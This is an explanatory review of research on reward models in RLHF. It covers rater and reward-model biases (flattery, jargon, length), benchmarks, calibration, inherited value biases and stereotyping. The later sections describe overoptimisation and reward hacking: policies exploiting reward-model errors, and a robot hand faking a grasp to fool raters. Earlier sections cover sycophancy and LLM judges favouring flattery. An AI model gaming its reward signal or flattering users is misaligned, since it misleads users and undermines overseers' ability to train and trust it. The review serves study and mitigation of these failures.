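Researchers have to show a reward model and people the same pairs of answers to find out whether the model has a stronger bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add one of these features, then rewrite it again to remove the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. The flattering version of an answer about the benefits of exercise began, "You're absolutely right to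 ask about exercise!"

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses, and the majority vote was taken as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, scored the same pairs. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance.

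The average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. When people saw a feature in isolation, they leaned slightly against it on average, so the reward models had mostly learned a preference that people didn't have in this test. The result is often described instead as reward models exaggerating people's weak biases.

Reward models may have picked up a preference for jargon from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons where only one of the two answers used jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Technical terms probably appear more often in answers by a model that knows the subject, so raters may have chosen those answers for their content. A reward model can then learn to reward the terms themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference, that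 people notice a feature more when it is the only thing that differs between two answers.

By contrast, reward models gave the version with a list the higher score 89.5% of the time, and people preferred that version about as often. The reward models had therefore learned a preference that people share, at least for short factual questions.

People chose the flattering version about half the time, and reward models did so at a similar rate. But people and reward models disagreed on about 40% of individual pairs, not far below the 50% expected if their choices were unrelated. Language models used as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces raters with such a judge could therefore add a bias that the raters did not show. The flattery was quite crude, and people might react differently to more skilful flattery.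 With 100 pairs per feature, each human percentage is uncertain by up to 10 points in either direction.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They added an unwanted feature to rejected responses and trained the models to keep preferring the original choice. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The models had not favored these two features more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected. A developer needs to measure what people want before deciding that a reward model's preference is too strong.

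### Whether expertise, tools or time help

Wrong answers can persuade raters who are short of time. The best remedy is much less clear, because the experiments above didn't vary time, expertise or tools separately.

Raters can miss many factual errors even with access to a search engine. Hosking and colleagues told their error-finding raters to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but these raters reported factual errors in ordinary outputs at about a fifth of the researchers' rate. They may have spent too little time checking. Raters earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to read two outputs and check each for seven kinds of error. The researchers checked carefully, but they also knew more about language models and had a personal interest in the result, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

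Asking raters more specific questions seems to help and adds little work. Hosking and colleagues also asked the raters who had looked for errors to give an overall score. For almost every kind of error, their scores tracked the errors more closely than did those of raters who had judged only overall quality. This only helps with errors that raters notice.

Having several people vote helps only if most of them can recognise the wrong answer. If each rater has a 70% chance of preferring the correction, a majority of five will prefer it 84% of the time. If a convincing misconception lowers each rater's chance to 45%, the majority will prefer the correction only 41% of the time. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's judgements to reduce sycophancy, but this would make the result worse for any misconception that fools most raters, where someone has to know or look up the answer.

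Training and supervision can bring raters closer to the developer's criterion. Raters in the 2019 summarisation project had favoured copied sentences. Stiennon and colleagues later supervised their raters much more closely, and agreement with the researchers was much higher. They also changed other things, including the number of summaries a rater saw, so we can't credit all of the improvement to supervision.

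AI systems can also help raters check answers, but a persuasive assistant can sway raters too. Hosking and colleagues cite Si and colleagues (2023), who found that people relied too much on a language model's explanations when these were convincing but wrong.

### When length or warmth is a real preference

A feature can change people's choices without being a bias. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the right length for a summary depends on how much detail the reader wants, so the desired length is part of the task. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive, which looks more like a preference for detail than for length itself. Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common source of disagreement in contested pairs, which means that many people prefer the shorter answer. Removing every effect of length from the score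 would ignore both the people who want more detail and those who prefer shorter answers.

One way to tell the difference is to ask whether people would still want the longer answer if they knew the extra words added nothing. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, the short answer was that exercise improves cardiovascular health. The long one used the phrase "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality" and added details about jogging for 30 minutes a day. A reader might want the jogging details, but hardly anyone benefits from the longer phrase.

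Warmth also needs to be distinguished from sycophancy. Someone who writes about a bereavement is usually not making a claim that needs correcting, and a cold answer would be worse than a warm one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A response can also kindly tell the user that they are mistaken.

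Warmth and sycophancy can be hard to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training language models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own experiment, a language model scored outputs by criteria that emphasised values such as empathy or supportiveness. A small policy trained on those scores agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played down the same values. They had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

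The hardest case is a user who sincerely prefers to hear that a false belief is true but may also want to know the truth. A written criterion can specify how raters should handle such cases. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every agreeable response would not resolve them, because it would also penalise responses that agree with users who are right.

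## How well trained reward models predict human choices: benchmarks and audits

The basic test of a reward model is its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which it scores the rater's chosen output higher. Random scoring would get 50%. If disagreements among InstructGPT's raters came from independent mistakes, even a perfect model would match their choices only about 84% of the time.

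Early reward models for language landed between those two figures. InstructGPT's reward models got 72.4% for the raters who had supplied their training data and 69.6% for raters left out of training. Both look modest, but part of the shortfall comes from the raters' own mistakes. If the model picks the better output with probability q, then

0.84q + 0.16(1 − q) = accuracy

An accuracy of 69.6% gives q = 0.79, and 72.4% gives q = 0.83, about as good as a single rater. The calculation assumes that the model and the raters make unrelated mistakes. A model trained on raters' choices will probably repeat some of their mistakes, which would make its true success rate lower.

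Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters. Doubling the model size raised held-out accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of training comparisons raised it by about 1.1. They also tested their larger reward model on altered summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When raters made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate set of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But when the edits also made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time, a gap that the overall figures don't show.

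### RewardBench and the switch to right answers

Teams test their reward models on different held-out comparisons, so their accuracies can't show whose model is better. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a common test, in which every item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that the test has 2,985 prompts and that many chat items reuse answers from two existing chatbot tests, with labels that people checked by hand. Other items pair working code with buggy code, or a refusal with an answer that complies. Some include answers written to look better than they are.

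Most of these items test whether a reward model recognises a correct or appropriate answer, not whether it predicts what people choose. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* presents PPE, a benchmark with 18,593 prompts. Part of PPE, by contrast, records the preferences of a varied group of people. Even a perfect model would score below 100% on that part, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

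Reward models soon came close to a perfect score on RewardBench. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model that once led the public ranking, scored 95.0% (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) responded with *RewardBench 2*, a harder test of 1,865 prompts. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score. The last column of the table gives results for the top model in their comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork.

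| Type of item | Prompts | How the team identified right answers | Top model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models both judged the answer accurate | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | A majority vote among answers, then a manual check | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | A written rubric, then a manual check | 96.7% |
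| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers responded to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | People checked questions with several right answers | 81.2% |

These items all test correctness rather than human preference, because Malik and colleagues consider preferences too subjective to serve as a target. Some of the decisions about what counts as correct are open to question. A factual error that both language models missed would enter the test as an accurate answer. Each safety item has one response that declines the request and three that comply. If declining is always the right answer, a reward model could get a perfect score on these items by always scoring refusals highest.

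### Why scores fell by about 20 points

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, and INF-ORM fell from 95.0% to 76.5%. Part of the drop comes from the new format, which requires a model to score the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. If a model scores the right answer above any given wrong one 95% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it scores the right answer above all three 0.95³ = 86% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, because a right answer with an unusually low score tends to lose several at once, so the actual chance is somewhat higher than 86%. The new format therefore explains at most about half of INF-ORM's drop.

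The rest must come from the items themselves. INF-ORM scored 41.9% on precise instructions, where guessing would score 25%. About 70% of the prompts were previously unpublished requests from real users, so developers couldn't have tuned their models to them. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own models, which the team had not tuned to either benchmark.

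The Skywork model averaged 84.1% across the six types of prompt, which count equally. It scored 66.3% on the prompts with precise instructions, but there are only 160 of them, so that score is uncertain by about seven points either way. It still affects the average as much as the score on the 495 focus prompts. These results date from 2025, and newer models may have passed the 84.1%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested AI judges on the same benchmark in June 2026, but its results aren't comparable because it left out the ties and set aside 100 items of each other type for development. That left only 60 items with precise instructions for testing.

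Malik and colleagues also trained reward models to see what affects the scores. Training on two sets of comparisons worked better than training on either alone. Eight of their eighteen best models had gone through the comparisons twice, although developers usually stop after one pass. On maths, the choice of starting language model mattered most. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that is good at maths, beat reward models ten times its size built on Llama. What a reward model can recognise therefore depends heavily on what its language model learned before training on comparisons.

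### Whether an 80% prediction means 80%

Accuracy depends only on which output gets the higher score. Suppose a reward model predicts that raters will choose A over B 80% of the time, and they do. If developers doubled all its scores, it would predict 94%. Its accuracy would stay the same, but its prediction would be too high. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted percentages match how often raters choose the favoured output, so that among all the pairs where it predicts 80%, they choose that output 80% of the time.

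Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues to test whether a reward model's confidence matches how often it agrees with human raters. They trained a 417-million-parameter model, sorted its predictions into ten groups by confidence, and checked how often each group matched the raters' choices. The predictions were well calibrated on Reddit summaries, and larger models and more data improved calibration further. The test covers only small models and one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about the reward models behind current chatbots.

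Calibration also doesn't show why a prediction is uncertain. A prediction of 55% might mean that raters are split, or that the model was trained on too little similar text. To tell these causes apart, Gleave and Irving trained several reward models with different randomly initialized last layers and different training comparisons. Disagreement between the models about a pair was supposed to indicate a lack of training data. But the correlation between their disagreement and their error was at most 0.36, and using disagreement to choose new comparisons worked no better than choosing them at random. The researchers suspect that the models were too alike because they all started from the same language model.

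A calibrated model can still fail to distinguish contested pairs from settled ones. Suppose raters choose the favoured output 98% of the time in half of the pairs and 62% of the time in the other half. A model that predicts 80% for every pair is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives settled and contested pairs the same gap in scores. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models, which gave contested pairs gaps about as large as settled ones. One of the public models they tested, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model based on Gemma, was third on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, so a model could rank high for accuracy without making this distinction.

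Training data contribute to the problem because, as Fang and colleagues point out, developers often reduce several raters' votes to the majority's choice. A three-to-two vote then looks the same as a five-to-nothing vote, and the model learns to make the same prediction for both. If developers keep the vote shares, the three-to-two vote trains the model towards a 60% probability for the majority's choice, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the two responses' rewards.

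The ties in RewardBench 2 are a related test, made up of questions with several equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score them all about the same and above any wrong answer. A model gets credit when the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among its scores for the right ones. The models in the published ranking got between 67% and 91% on these items. A model could do well on them and still miss contested pairs, because people who disagree about a long or short answer often have strong preferences, while nobody strongly prefers red or green as an answer here.

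### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Benchmarks only cover the answers their makers include. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this limit by testing every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 256,000 for models based on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Meta's Llama.

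Models trained for the same purpose gave surprisingly different rankings. One developer had used the same comparisons to train two of the ten models, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model scored versions of "love" and "wonder" highly, while the Llama model ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked items were mostly words for violence and abuse, and the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

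The team compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices between more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The average correlation between a reward model's ranking and the human one was 0.29, measured by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A reward model and the human ranking therefore agreed on about 65% of pairs. Reward models agreed more with each other, on about 78% of pairs (a τ of 0.55).

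Visitors to the website ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The models tended to rank feelings such as unconditional love highest, though one gave its highest score to "Sports bra". Some of the gap is unsurprising, because the website shows pictures and its visitors aren't a representative sample.

The low scores for some social groups are harder to dismiss. People ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. In the one-word test, "blacks" and "homosexuals" were among the lowest-scoring tokens for the two models from the same developer. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for these groups appear mostly in rejected answers, because developers collect many hostile prompts to teach models to avoid harm. A further search for short answers supports this explanation, as one model gave "Jews" a very low score as an answer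 to both the greatest and the worst thing ever. A low score is right for the second question, but together the two results look more like a penalty on the word than a judgement about the people. A policy trained on such scores might avoid mentioning these groups even when it should.

### Values inherited from the starting model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by asking why some reward models prefer "love" and others "freedom". They used psychologists' lists of words associated with agency (individual goals, such as "success" or "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" or "friends"). Across 54 versions of the question and the same ten reward models, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the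 worst thing ever. On average, the top ten answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The same difference appeared in the language models before they were turned into reward models. The team used the relation behind DPO, in which the ratio of two policies' probabilities implies a score. They treated Llama as if it had been trained from Gemma and calculated which answers the implied reward would favour, giving more weight to answers that at least one of the models was likely to produce. "Freedom" ranked first, and "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting mark. They repeated this for 21 combinations of model sizes, and "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all of them.

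They also trained new reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in values narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. In further runs, the two models needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to become similar. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. The gap was still large in an existing pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

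A likely reason is that few comparisons bear on whether freedom matters more than love. On questions that raters' choices don't settle, the network keeps the preference it started with. This result is evidence against the idea that a reward model's preferences come only from raters. But the evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, which are a weak guide to how a reward model scores a page of advice. It also can't show which starting model is closer to what people want, because the team compared the models with each other but did not measure the raters' own values.

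### Stereotypes and moral judgement

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, mainly reward models, on questions about safety, morality and stereotypes, and examined five in detail. The first three tests in the table use existing datasets that specify a right answer, so guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Safe over unsafe answer | Action that follows a social norm | Ethics questions |
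| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.0% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| Skywork, 8B | 92.8% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.5% | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.0% | 75.1% |
| Eurus, 7B | 83.2% | 84.0% | 95.1% | 72.1% |

Among these five strong models, the one with the highest RewardBench score was not the best on any of the other tests, and the one with the lowest score was the best at recognising social norms. But across 24 models of very different quality, RewardBench scores correlated closely with accuracy on these tests (rank correlation 0.80).

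To test for stereotypes, the researchers had reward models score several possible continuations of a short context. In one example, a man is from the Middle East, and the continuation calls him either a pacifist or a probable terrorist. Leading reward models tended to score the continuation that goes against the stereotype higher for race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and profession. These opposite biases can cancel out in an average over all four categories, so a biased model can come out near zero and look neutral. Across the 24 models, a higher RewardBench score went with less stereotyping about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). It went with more stereotyping about gender (−0.37), but that could be chance with so few models.

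Small changes to such a test can reverse its result. On one set of everyday moral questions, INF-ORM picked the acceptable action only 39.4% of the time, worse than guessing. When the researchers reworded the prompt to state the task, the figure rose to 99.6%. The model could evidently tell the actions apart, but the first prompt had not made clear what a good response would be. Any audit that relies on a single wording, including the one-word test, could mislead in the same way.

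### Whose opinions the scores match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the opinions of different groups of people. The opinions came from 60 overlapping demographic groups' answers to 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's US surveys, and from PRISM, the international dataset of people's ratings of chatbots.

The method turns scores into something like a survey result. The reward model scores each possible answer to a question, and the exponentials of the scores, rescaled to add up to one, become shares. Suppose three ordered answers score 1, 0.5 and 0. The shares are then 51%, 31% and 19%. If a group's answers split 30%, 40% and 30%, the match is 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. (For ordered answers, the measure adds up the differences between the cumulative shares, divides by the number of answers minus one, and subtracts the result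 from 1.)

The overall match depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 for all PRISM participants together. But the seven models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the US surveys. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. Elle also added descriptions to the prompt to steer the models towards particular groups, but found no evidence that this overcame their biases.

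By this measure, a reward model that scores all answers equally can appear to match people very well. If all three answers in the example had the same score, each would get a third of the share, and the match would rise from 0.84 to 0.97. A model whose scores lie close together will therefore do well on any question that divides people. For the same reason, groups whose members disagree more among themselves may look better represented. The size of the gaps also depends on each model's arbitrary scale, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez avoid comparing raw gaps between models. The consistent order of the groups is more informative than the individual values, but part of that order could come from how divided each group is.

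### Fixed outputs and recorded choices

All of these tests use outputs selected in advance, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from their trained policies, the reward models agreed with raters only 62% of the time. Raters also found such pairs harder to judge, so the low agreement isn't entirely due to the reward models. But accuracy on one set of outputs doesn't guarantee accuracy on another, and whether it predicts the result of training is a separate question.

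A benchmark's results depend on how its correct answers were chosen, as well as on which outputs it tests. A held-out test treats a rater's choice as correct even when the rater made a mistake. RewardBench 2 avoids this problem for questions with a checkable answer, but much of what people ask for has none. For the post about the beach date, a held-out test can show whether the reward model predicted which of two summaries a hired rater chose. To learn which summary helped, researchers would need to know what advice the man received and how the date went, which nobody recorded.

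## What happens when a system is trained against the score: experiments and released products

Benchmarks test a reward model on outputs chosen in advance, but training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it overrates. Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores one output in 1,000 above all outputs without the fault, perhaps because the output contains an impressive but invented statistic. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an output, so the fault lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a policy writes 16 outputs and developers keep the one with the highest score, they have a 1.6% chance of keeping a faulty one. With 1,000 outputs the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%.

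Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring outputs more probable whether or not the scores are accurate. Overoptimisation means training a policy so hard against a reward model that the score keeps rising while real quality falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Early cases in Pong and summarisation

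In one experiment with Pong, a simple table-tennis video game, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, instead of throughout as they normally did. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had captured only part of the game's reward, probably because the early clips contained few examples of good attacking play. Rater error can't explain the result, because a program made the comparisons using the game's real reward.

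Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human judges. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had raters compare the policies' summaries with those written by Reddit posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, raters' preference for the policies' summaries fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually raters judged the summaries to be worse as their scores rose.

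One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting policy. For a 48-token summary, this means each token was typically about 180 times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting one. The raters' comparisons contained little or no text like this policy's summaries.

### Measuring the rise and fall with a simulated judge

Tracing this curve precisely would require raters to judge outputs at many stages of training, for many reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of human raters. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against a small reward model and measured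 quality with the gold model.

The simpler of their two optimisation methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n outputs and the small reward model picks one. This has a KL divergence from the starting policy of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of that divergence, the change in the gold score closely followed

quality = d(a − b·d)

Here a is how fast quality rises at first, and b is how strongly further optimisation works against that rise. Both constants depend on the small reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5, where it is 2.5 above its starting level. At d = 10, it is back at its starting level. The next table shows how many outputs it takes to move along this curve.

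| Outputs to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Change in quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |

With these constants, nobody could reach the peak by sampling. But a worse reward model has a larger b, and at b = 0.25 quality peaks at d = 2, when the policy writes about 150 outputs per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing than if they had seen all the data first.

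For reinforcement learning, a slightly different curve fitted better:

quality = d(a − b·log d)

The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly after its peak. Quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice for best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

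Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from the training, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

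Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect on quality as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, and found that the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning fitted them too. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

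### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the scores would make optimisation less effective but wouldn't normally make quality fall. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 across outputs, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.25. An output's expected distance above average in quality is then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of its distance above average in score. An output that scores 2 points above average is expected to be 1.6 points better than average, and one that scores 4 points above average is expected to be 3.2 points better. Choosing the highest-scoring output is therefore still best, although its quality will tend to be somewhat lower than its score.

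Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the training comparisons. If longer answers were nearly always better in those comparisons, a reward model could learn that length is good without learning where this stops being true. Training against that model would then make answers longer, well past the point where extra length helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

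### What a simulated judge leaves out

The gold model labelled every pair without mistakes or disagreement, which human raters can't do. Gao and colleagues also point out that different reward models may make related errors. The gold model and the small ones were all based on GPT-3, so they may have shared weaknesses. If a policy learned to exploit a shared weakness, the gold score would rise too, and the result would look like an improvement.

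The experiment also can't detect outputs that fool people. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold model trained on those raters' choices would give the trick a high score. The curve therefore measures how far a small reward model's scores depart from those of the larger gold model. The gap between the small model's scores and how useful the outputs are could be wider.

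The main finding still has good support, because Stiennon and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall with real raters. The exact position of the peak is much less certain, and a developer can't assume it will be the same for a different reward model, task or group of people.

### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on what a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons:

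gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality across outputs, and p is the fraction of compared outputs that are relevant to a new prompt. The formula assumes that the quality of each output is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the best of 2M draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average.

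If p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter, the gain is at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third. The formula also suggests that each doubling of the number of comparisons supports only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence, and that going further risks overoptimisation.

The team tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best quality reached, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so these results support slow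 growth much more clearly than the exact formula. The tests on the two larger models did favour the square root. The pattern also held when the team randomly reversed about a third of the labels.

The theory pessimistically assumes that a comparison contains no information about outputs outside the pair, whereas a neural network can sometimes apply what it learned from one answer to a new one. The experiments used neural networks, and their results still grew slowly. However, Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

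### Whether more accurate reward models train better policies

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If one reward model scores answer A two points above answer B and another scores it only 0.02 points above, both rank the answers correctly, but the second pushes the policy towards A only a hundredth as strongly.

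Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe this difference using reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across outputs the policy is likely to write. They prove that training is slow when reward variance is low, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't fix this if the reward model separates unlikely outputs well and likely ones poorly.

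To test this, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons. Some comparisons used outputs from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the rest came from a public dataset called UltraFeedback. They treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality of each output and used them to label all the comparisons. They also made an artificial reward model that ranked outputs exactly as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between scores. They put all the scores on the same overall scale before comparing the models.

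| Prompts with the policy's own outputs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial model with perfect ranking | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial model improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate reward models even worked better than training directly on ArmoRM's scores. Across the six reward models, the improvement in true quality after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of reward variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the improvement than either did alone,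 at 0.94.

The negative correlation comes from only six models, one of which the team built specifically to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so it doesn't mean that developers should prefer inaccurate reward models. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on. With an imperfect reward model, true quality stopped improving sooner and could eventually fall. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but much less so on the policy's own outputs trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. A benchmark that uses only other systems' outputs can't detect this drop in accuracy.

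Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models with RewardBench scores between 65.4 and 90.9. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every starting policy. Training against it raised its own score the most, but because it was inaccurate, true quality didn't improve to match. The best reward model depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking can suit every developer. For best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a reward model with perfect accuracy is always the best choice.

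### Fresh comparisons, ensembles and discounts for uncertainty

Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the cause of the problem most directly, because raters then judge the outputs that the current reward model scores highly. In Pong, a few comparisons between endless rallies and rallies that end in a point could correct the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting raises quality by b·d·log k.

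For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.3, a single round of reinforcement learning that covers a distance of 10 improves quality by 3.1, while four rounds of 2.5 each improve it by 7.3 in total. These figures are predictions from the fitted curve. The researchers did not test them by training over several rounds, and they expect the curve to fail for very short rounds. New comparisons also don't correct a bias that the raters share, such as a liking for flattery.

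An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. Suppose three reward models score a sound answer at 2, 2 and 2, and a padded one at 6, 1 and 1. The padded answer has the higher average but the lower minimum, so a developer who trains on the minimum avoids favoring it. But if all three models overrate padding and score the padded answer at 4, both the average and the minimum favor it, and the developer sees no disagreement that would reveal the error.

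The reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors when they start from the same language model and learn from similar comparisons. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement between such models was only weakly related to their errors. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies, by Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation in language models. Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

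A more gradual approach is to reduce the reward when it seems unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) does this when an ensemble of models disagrees about the value of an action or when raters differ widely in scoring it. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, which it defines as getting a high reward without achieving the real goal. However, the experiments used small grid worlds, simulated robots and simulated raters. The method assumes that large errors come with high uncertainty, so it can't catch a mistake that every model and rater makes. If applied to a chatbot, it might also penalise an answer just because people disagree about it.

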